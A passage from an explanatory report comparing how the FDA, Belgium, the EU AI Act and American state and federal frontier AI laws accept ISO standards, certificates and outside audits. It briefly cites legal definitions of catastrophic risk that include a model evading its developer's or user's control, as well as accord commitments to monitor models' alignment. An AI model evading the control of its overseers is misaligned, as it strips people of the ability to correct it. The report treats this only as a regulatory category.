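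Participation does not give a firm a permanent right to have its audit reports accepted either. The FDA's *Third Party Inspection (Devices)* states that the agency "will continue to accept" the reports, while its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, updated in December 2025, states that it "may continue to accept" them. The agency could presumably go back to inspecting everyone if the audits proved unreliable.

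The FDA took a different approach, adopting a standard without accepting certificates in place of its own inspections. Its new quality rule, which came into force on 2 February 2026, makes the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 part of American law. A manufacturer that follows the standard therefore meets most of the FDA's quality requirements, though the FDA has added some of its own. According to the FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, the agency will neither require nor issue certificates, and holding one "will not exempt a manufacturer from an FDA inspection".

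The FDA explains that its inspectors assess compliance with regulations and go where the risk is highest, while outside auditors assess conformity with a standard on a fixed schedule. Under the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, American law prevails wherever ISO 13485 conflicts with it. A revised edition of ISO 13485 takes effect in the United States only after the FDA has evaluated it and amended its rule.

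The rule also lets inspectors demand a manufacturer's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and its management reviews, which they could not do under the old regulation. The FDA reasoned that manufacturers already give these documents to other regulators. Inspectors can now see which problems managers knew about and what they did about them, although a company could reasonably object that its staff will write less candid internal audits if inspectors can read them.

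The same agency accepts MDSAP audits but refuses ordinary certificates, although both rest on ISO 13485. The most likely reason is who controls the audit. In MDSAP, the regulators recognise the auditors, add their national requirements and receive the report. An ordinary certifier answers to an accreditation body and delivers its report to the client who pays for it. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI developers are ordinary certificates in this sense, and AI regulators have no counterpart to MDSAP. A regulator that approves of the content of ISO/IEC 42001 could still copy the 2026 rule by writing the useful parts of the standard into its own requirements and sending its own inspectors.

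### Belgium: a certificate that shifts the burden of proof

Belgium gives ISO/IEC 27001 certificates more legal force than either American agency gives the certificates it sees. Under the Belgian law implementing NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, an essential organisation such as a hospital or a power company can use a certificate to show that it has taken the required security measures. The organisation must prove that the certificate's scope matches the systems the law covers and that the statement of applicability includes the controls the law requires. The law then presumes compliance unless someone shows otherwise, though the national cybersecurity authority can still inspect.

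If a hospital's certificate covers only its data centre, the hospital cannot use it to show that the network connecting its infusion pumps is secure. It would have to extend the certificate's scope, which means another audit, or prove the network's security some other way. An organisation whose certificate covers all the right systems could still fail the second condition. NIS2 requires measures for supplier security, so the certificate would not match the requirements if the organisation had left the supplier controls out of its statement of applicability.

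A regulator can check the two documents much faster than it can carry out a full inspection, and the check would expose uncertainties in AI developers' certificates early. Under a frontier AI law with the Belgian conditions, for example, OpenAI would have to show that the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate includes the systems holding its unreleased models before claiming any benefit for those systems.

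The check cannot show how well a control works. Two companies whose statements of applicability list identical access controls may protect their model weights very differently. A regulator that presumes compliance on this basis must itself prove that the weaker company falls short, possibly after its weights have been stolen.

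## Why did the EU adopt its own quality standard instead of accepting ISO/IEC 42001?

The EU's AI Act also uses a presumption, but unlike the Belgian one, it applies to any company that meets a particular standard, certified or not. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the standards that count. DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), written weeks after ISO published the standard, predicted that the European standards bodies would adopt it and that it would gain this legal status. The bodies instead wrote their own standard, EN 18286, which was published in July 2026.

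EN 18286 supports the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in fields such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, fall under a separate chapter with its own duties. A regulator of frontier developers is mostly concerned with that chapter. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was about high-risk systems, but the EU's reasons for not accepting the standard apply more widely.

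### How a standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and that gives a legal benefit to those who follow it. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act. It sent the request to two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. They gave the work to a joint committee, whose experts draft by consensus. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote. Consultants also assess whether the draft meets the Commission's request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*.

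A European standard has legal effect only after the Commission accepts it and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001, as the lawyers had predicted, but the Commission has not cited it. The adoption is why the British edition is called BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, since "EN" marks a European standard.

Anyone who meets a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that they also meet the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The standard's Annex ZA matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption applies only to the matches listed there.

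Suppose the imaginary developer from the earlier sections sells software that ranks job applicants and follows a cited standard on quality management. The developer is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, so an official who thinks its testing procedures are too weak has to show why. If the software ranks women lower because of poor training data, the developer cannot rely on that presumption, because the Act's data requirements are in a different article. The developer may also comply without following the standard, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements itself.

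### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

European standards bodies normally defer to ISO and IEC where an international standard exists, partly because of a World Trade Organization agreement meant to stop countries from using standards to block trade. In slides from early 2024, the European Commission encouraged the drafters to use ISO and IEC work, provided the result was fully aligned with EU values.

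In May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the Act, indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act's final text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the standard helps a company set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act.

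The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explained the mismatch more fully in an October 2024 brief. The first difference is that the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while international standards on AI risk mostly treat risk as anything that could keep an organisation from its objectives, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer. This objection is fair but easy to overstate, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require an impact assessment, though the company still decides how much harm it will accept.

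The other difference is that the AI Act is product law and regulates each system a provider puts on the market, while ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation. An auditor who samples the records of a company with forty AI products might never examine the one that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, that system needs its own risk management, testing and documentation, however well the company manages the others.

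Smith adds a third obstacle, probably the hardest to remove. A harmonised standard may not leave key decisions to the provider's discretion, such as, in his example, the choice of controls from the lists in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001. If a company could leave out a control and still meet the standard, the authorities would have to presume that it met a legal duty it might have done nothing about. Belgium deals with the same problem by checking each organisation's statement of applicability, but the presumption attached to a standard includes no such check.

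The EU accepts ISO quality standards when they suit its law. For medical devices, the European edition of ISO 13485 gives a presumption of conformity, and its added annexes show which legal duties it covers. But ISO wrote that standard for regulatory purposes, as its full title states, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for any organisation that wants to manage AI responsibly. The full title of EN 18286 ends with "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", so its drafters seem to have had the medical standard in mind.

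Writing its own standard did not settle who gets to write the EU's rules. In questions to the Commission, campaigners pointed out that small firms, academics and civil society have less of a voice at ISO. The European Commission (2025) replied that its request to CEN and CENELEC dealt with this point, but the same answers mention a committee meeting held at Microsoft's office in Dublin. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, later complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission ensures transparency in adopting these standards (European Commission, reply to the inquiry). On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

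The other drawback was delay. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists late standards among the reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 would not have prevented the delay, because the missing standards also cover topics such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

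### What EN 18286 adds

The drafting committee got approval to start on the standard in October 2024. National bodies circulated a draft for comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It was the only standard cited under the Act by late October.

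CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went out for comment, treats quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, whereas a company following ISO 9001 aims to satisfy its customers as well as the law. The draft therefore has a provider begin by identifying the rules that apply to its systems, setting the scope of its quality management system and writing a strategy for compliance.

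Under the clauses that follow, the provider determines the stages of the system's life cycle and controls its design, testing, data and documentation. After release, the provider manages suppliers and changes, monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents to the authorities. An informative annex covers consulting affected people about their fundamental rights. The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability.

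Some of the Act's requirements have counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001, but these are often weaker. For example, one ISO control requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but a company can leave the control out if it gives a reason. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities and to include a procedure for doing so in their quality system. A company that left out the ISO control because it had never had an incident could keep its certificate, but would not comply with the Act.

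One annex of the draft maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another maps them to those of ISO 9001. The published edition keeps the mapping, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) suggests that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system use it to connect their existing arrangements to the Act. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, expected that most organisations could adapt their systems rather than rebuild them. That seems right for areas such as staff competence, internal roles and document control.

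However, the mapping has no legal effect. It shows where the two standards cover the same subject, but it doesn't show that meeting a clause in one means meeting the matching clause in the other. A regulator comparing a certificate with the Act could use the mapping to find the relevant clauses, but would still have to read both and then look at what the company does.

### Which duties the presumption covers

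Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must include, such as a compliance strategy, testing procedures, data management, record-keeping and a framework that makes named managers accountable. The Commission asked for a standard covering all thirteen, and the draft, EN 18286, has clauses on each of the main subjects. But three of the thirteen refer to duties set out in other articles: risk management (Article 9), monitoring after release (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73). A separate standard on risk management is still in preparation, so a provider that follows EN 18286 can show that its system includes risk management, but probably not that the risk management is good enough.

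The overlap with Article 11, on technical documentation, is narrower. According to Smith, the standard governs how a provider produces, checks and maintains the documents. The Act's Annex IV lists what the documents must contain for each system, such as its design and test results. A provider with an excellent documentation procedure could still leave out test results that the annex requires. The exact extent of the presumption for both articles depends on the entries in Annex ZA.

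Read literally, Article 40(1) of the Act gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article that EN 18286 was mainly written to support. The provision, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk AI. That section consists of Articles 8 to 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. In the revised text of its standardisation request, the European Commission likewise describes the presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15.

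Lawmakers seem to have assumed otherwise. In 2026 they added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that instructs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The paragraph refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in both Sections 2 and 3. The wider reading will probably prevail, because the Commission has cited the standard and the citation would otherwise achieve little. But the new paragraph concerns future joint standards, so a provider facing a fine over its quality system could not be sure of winning on this point. Its position on Article 11 would be stronger, because that article is in Section 2.

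A provider gains the presumption of conformity by meeting the standard and does not need a certificate. A certificate under EN 18286 could still help persuade an official that the provider meets the standard. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. For some biometric systems and many regulated products, however, notified bodies examine the quality system. These are assessors that a government has designated under EU product law.

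Harmonised standards can also determine whether a manufacturer needs a notified body, because some EU product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they have applied those standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every requirement in Section 2. EN 18286 falls far short of covering them all, so manufacturers cannot use the option until more standards or specifications are available.

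None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's own list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Regulators will have little experience of how well EN 18286 works before 2028.

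### Other evidence that the Act accepts

The Act has several more clauses that give effect to compliance with another regime.

| Clause | What counts | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(3) | A quality system required by sector law, as for medical devices | The provider can build the AI requirements into it | All the required elements must still be there |
| Article 17(4) | A financial firm's compliance with EU rules on internal governance | Fulfils most of the duty to have a quality system | Risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting remain |
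| Article 42(2) | A certificate or statement under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal | Presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 | Only as far as the certificate or statement covers it |
| Article 42(3), new in 2026 | Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products | Deemed compliance with the same part of Article 15 | Only if the conditions in that law are met |
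| Article 2(13), new in 2026 | Equivalent or higher protection under listed product laws | The Commission can limit overlapping duties | Overall protection must not fall |

The clause for financial firms is carefully drafted. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system already has supervisors who examine its governance, so the Act does not require a second set of roles and committees. But those supervisors have mainly looked for dangers to the bank, and an unfair score harms the applicant. The three duties that remain would reveal such harm. An AI regulator could take the same approach by accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for general management while keeping its own requirements on dangers to the public.

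Only the cybersecurity clause in the table lets a certificate create a presumption of conformity, and only if the certificate comes from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which all five large American developers hold, does not qualify. Even a qualifying certificate may cover only part of the duty, because Article 15 also deals with attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that make a model fail.

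Deemed compliance under Article 42(3) goes further than a presumption, since the article does not mention rebuttal. It applies where the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the declaration of conformity under that law covers the AI Act's requirements. Manufacturers write these declarations themselves, so in some cases a system may fulfil the AI Act's cybersecurity duty based on the manufacturer's own statement, although the authorities can still investigate whether it is true.

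### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 40 also provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but none exists. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of such models, while its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

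A developer that signs the safety chapter makes ten commitments. It writes a Safety and Security Framework (another name for a frontier AI framework), then identifies and analyses the risks of each model. It uses criteria set in advance to decide whether those risks are acceptable, protects the model against misuse and theft, and reports the results to the AI Office. The duties behind these commitments have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

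Signing the Code has less legal effect than meeting a harmonised standard. The recitals of the 2026 regulation state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. To demonstrate compliance, a provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the burden of proof does not pass to the AI Office. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code covers the Act's obligations.

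The Code also covers how a company organises itself, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is most likely to help there. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns who at the provider is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret it, lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its Framework, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

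An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have checked that the developer assigned roles and provided resources for managing AI. The auditor would not necessarily have asked whether the person responsible for managing the risk of a biological attack is different from the person who checks that work, or whether the safety team could get enough computing power to test a model before its launch. The certificate therefore covers part of Commitment 8, and the AI Office would have to ask about the rest.

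Developers that do not sign have to show the AI Office by other means that they comply. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, also from July 2025, suggest that the provider compare its measures with those in a code the Commission has assessed as adequate (a gap analysis) and explain how its own measures fulfil the Act's obligations. Meta, which announced that month that it would not sign, is the obvious candidate for this approach.

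Providers are not legally required to follow this advice, but they have reasons to do so. The guidelines warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they manage their duties. For signatories, the guidelines say that the Commission will focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code and may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

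The advice makes the Code the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. It also leaves the comparison to the provider, which knows its own measures best but has the strongest interest in finding that nothing is missing. Suppose the imaginary developer declines to sign and reports that its certified management system already covers risk assessment. The AI Office can ask which models the certificate covers and what level of risk the developer treats as acceptable. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Office can use its powers under the Act to demand documents and evaluate the model.

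## When do American frontier AI laws accept another regime's rules or audits?

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier developers. These laws accept another regime's rules only where a federal rule is at least as strict as the state's own. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that could qualify, so probably no developer can use this provision yet. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not change a developer's duties under any of the three laws, and no American state gives an AI standard the legal force that EN 18286 has in Europe.

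California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) dates from September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and was amended in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois act as modelled in large part on the other two. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

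### What a frontier AI framework must contain

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Under SB 53 the framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters, and the other two states' lists are much the same:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
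- applying mitigations where the tests show a risk
- reviewing the tests and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- governing the company so that staff follow the framework
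- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute fixes which harms count, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that decision to the company. The developer still decides at what capability level a model becomes dangerous and which safeguards are enough.

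Standards enter the framework only through the first item, which requires the developer to describe how it incorporates them. No statute names the standards or requires a certificate. If the imaginary developer writes that its risk management follows ISO/IEC 42001 and that an accredited certifier audits it every year, it has addressed one of the ten items. The certificate might also support what it writes about internal governance, but would be of little use for biological weapons thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, defends this light-touch approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

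A developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. In Illinois and New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer's framework promises that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will always cover the research cluster where it keeps unreleased weights, and the certifier later removes the cluster from the certificate's scope, the developer may owe a penalty even though no statute required the certificate. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against making that promise.

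### Deemed compliance with federal rules

The Illinois act has the fullest version of deemed compliance. The state's emergency management agency, after consulting the attorney general, must list on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can declare that it will rely on one of these. The state then treats it as compliant with the matching state requirements, but only to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

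For example, Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a listed federal rule allowed only 48 hours, a developer that had declared its reliance on that rule and reported to the federal agency on the second day would also have met its Illinois duty. If it reported on the fifth day instead, it could not rely on federal compliance, and Illinois could pursue it.

California's clause is narrower because it covers only SB 53's incident reporting rules. A developer that follows a federal regime might avoid filing a second incident report, but it would still have to write a framework. California's Office of Emergency Services can also choose whether to designate anything, whereas the Illinois agency must designate whatever qualifies. A developer that fails to meet the chosen federal rule also violates SB 53, so California keeps its power to enforce.

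A regime qualifies in Illinois only if it covers incident reporting, the mitigation of catastrophic risk and independent third-party audits. Morrison Foerster points out that the California and New York provisions have no audit condition. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, and without the condition a developer could have avoided them by choosing a federal regime that didn't require any.

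Deemed compliance of this kind is a strong form of recognition, but it has good safeguards. The state compares two sets of rules once, in public, whereas with certificates it would have to examine each developer's papers.

The clause does not help a developer whose credentials are private or foreign. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the EU's Code of Practice is a federal document, so a signatory to the Code can copy text from its European framework but gets no legal credit for it. A private standard could qualify indirectly if a federal agency wrote it into a regulation, as the FDA did with ISO 13485, and Illinois then listed that regulation. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is federal guidance, but it requires neither incident reports nor audits, so it would be unlikely to count as equivalent.

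### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

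The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement with a mixed record in other industries. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also cover the developer's internal controls and governance, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

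A certifier that already audits the developer under ISO/IEC 42001 could also do the statutory audit if it has the required competence, and could collect much of the evidence for both in one visit. There are good reasons why the certificate itself would not replace the statutory audit. The developer chooses what the certificate covers, but it cannot leave its research division out of the framework the law requires, which must cover internal use and unreleased weights. The outcome of the statutory audit is also public, at least in redacted form, whereas a certification report goes to the client.

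The two audits do share a weakness, since a developer that faithfully follows a lax framework can pass both.

*A. 11636* (2026), a New York State Assembly bill introduced on 29 July and not yet law, would go further by adding a yearly third-party report to the RAISE Act. The verifier would check whether the developer complied with its framework and made only proper redactions, and would point out passages too vague to audit. It would also check whether the developer's statements to the public and to officials about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the findings. If a company advertised a certificate as proof of safety, the verifier could therefore contradict that claim. From 2029 developers could use only verifiers accredited by the state, so accreditation by a national body under ISO's rules would not be enough by itself.

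### California's reuse clause

Unlike Illinois, California does not require audits but has begun to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. Applicants submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, their handling of conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. IVOs may charge market rates, but their payment terms may not depend on their findings. The agency can suspend or end a designation, and must have procedures for considering misrepresentation, conflicts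 of interest and cybersecurity lapses when it does so.

One clause of SB 813 looks like a general rule for accepting outside audits. It requires the agency to minimise duplicate compliance obligations, where practicable, by allowing the use of reports, assessments, audits or assurance engagements prepared for substantially similar requirements. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, this offers a significant saving to organisations that have already paid for rigorous audits under the NIST framework, ISO 42001 or SOC 2, once they have done a gap analysis.

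The clause allows an existing audit to be used only "for purposes of this section", which covers how an auditor becomes and remains an IVO and puts no duty on developers. Another provision confirms that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California, so the clause removes no duplicate obligation for developers. It is most likely to help an auditor applying for designation. For example, a certifier could submit its accreditation body's assessment of how the certifier manages conflicts of interest, and the agency could accept that instead of asking for the same facts in a new form. The agency would probably still want fresh evidence that the certifier's staff can judge whether a model helps someone build a weapon, because accreditation does not test for that.

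The wording gives the broader reading some support. Developers commonly buy "audits" and "assurance engagements", and a neighbouring clause directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards so that results are comparable across frameworks. But even on the broader reading, an earlier audit counts only if it satisfies the section's own requirements, and a SOC 2 report on customer data would satisfy few requirements about catastrophic risk.

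Developers may get a similar benefit through an IVO's choice of methods. Each IVO proposes its own, and nothing in SB 813 stops it from proposing to start from a client's latest ISO/IEC 42001 audit report and test only what the report leaves open. When designating the IVO, the agency would decide how much reliance on earlier audits is acceptable. It would not see the results, however, because each IVO's yearly report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, governance and funding, not its findings about any developer.

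Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might count as one if its scope includes the developer's SB 53 framework, but might not if it covers only an office assistant. Registered auditors list their certifications and accreditations, refer to standards such as ISO's and NIST's in their operating procedures, and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client in the previous twelve months. Each report must state the audit's limits and whether the client followed its own safety standards.

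AB 1405 also recognises an existing regime, the professional licensing of auditors. Accountants and accounting firms in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy, which oversees them, count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules. That covers the firms that write SOC 2 reports. Mondaq mentions no equivalent for ISO certifiers, although accreditation bodies also examine their independence.

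On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up this process. The agency must now publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The registry of auditors is also due in 2027, though Mondaq's article gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether IVOs should work on site at frontier laboratories, whether they should verify companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models. If California required developers to have their frameworks verified, an earlier audit might partly meet that duty, and the state would need a clearer clause on reusing audits.

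### Protection in court

Some states reward the earlier use of a framework or an audit when something goes wrong. SB 813 does so cautiously. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it makes an audit to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO, so an ordinary certification audit may count if the agency identifies ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard.

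Mondaq's lawyers suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer if, for example, it recorded a weakness in the filter against weapons advice and the company left it unfixed for a year. The victims' lawyers would want to show the jury that finding. Under the same chapter, failing to comply with one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

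Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework. The act names NIST's profile for generative AI and accepts other nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management frameworks, which seem to include ISO/IEC 42001. The company does not need a certificate, though one would be useful evidence of substantial compliance. However, the act prohibits particular uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It does not require frontier developers to have a safety framework, so the defence does not let another regime's rules or audits satisfy such a requirement.

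Colorado was once the clearest American example. Its 2024 AI Act gave a defence to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework, and it named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removes many safety and testing requirements. A company accused of failing to give a notice gains little from showing that its risk management is sound, so the protection offered by following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 has probably lost most of its value in Colorado.

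### The White House accord

The federal government has so far obtained only promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". According to National Law Review, it describes four layers of control: companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports.

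The accord is voluntary and sets no auditor qualifications, test methods or duty to publish. A signatory could plausibly present its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certifier as the external auditor, and no official would be in a position to object. Illinois could hardly list the accord as an equivalent federal regime, because it is not a law or regulation and its audit commitment has none of the content that the Illinois act prescribes. The signatories did write that it may make sense, over time, to turn the accord's steps into law.

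### The FRONTIER Act

The leading attempt to do that, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), predates the accord. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require two outside checks. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, much like the audit in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate.

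| Audit | What the auditor judges | Who may do it | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, yearly from 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied | A competent third party with no financial interest | Public and state officials, redacted |
| New York bill, yearly | Compliance with the framework, and consistency of public statements | From 2029, verifiers the state accredits | Public summary; state officials may inspect the full text |
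| FRONTIER Act bill, yearly audit | Whether the developer substantially complied | A competent third party with no financial interest | Public and federal officials, redacted |
| FRONTIER Act bill, IVO assessment at least every six months | Whether the safeguards are adequate | A federally licensed IVO | Commerce Department in full; public version redacted |

The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its procedures, and two competent IVOs could reach different answers. An IVO would also have to report within seven days if new capabilities or information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, whereas a certifier might not return until the next surveillance audit.

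Nothing in the bill lets an existing certificate or audit replace either check. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates widely accepted approaches to risk mitigation, as under the state laws, and the yearly auditor must follow generally accepted auditing methods. The closest thing to reuse is a clause that lets an IVO subcontract part of its assessment to a specialist. For example, a firm that certifies companies under ISO/IEC 27001 could test the protection of model weights on the IVO's behalf. The firm would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report.

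A careless IVO would risk losing its licence but, in most cases, would not have to pay damages. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be adequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models it assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

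As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The audit area expressly includes requirements to obtain certification, attestation or accreditation. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Deemed compliance would then matter little, because few state duties would be left to satisfy.

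The bill does not delay this clause, but it would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and undergo the first audit. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready, and to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

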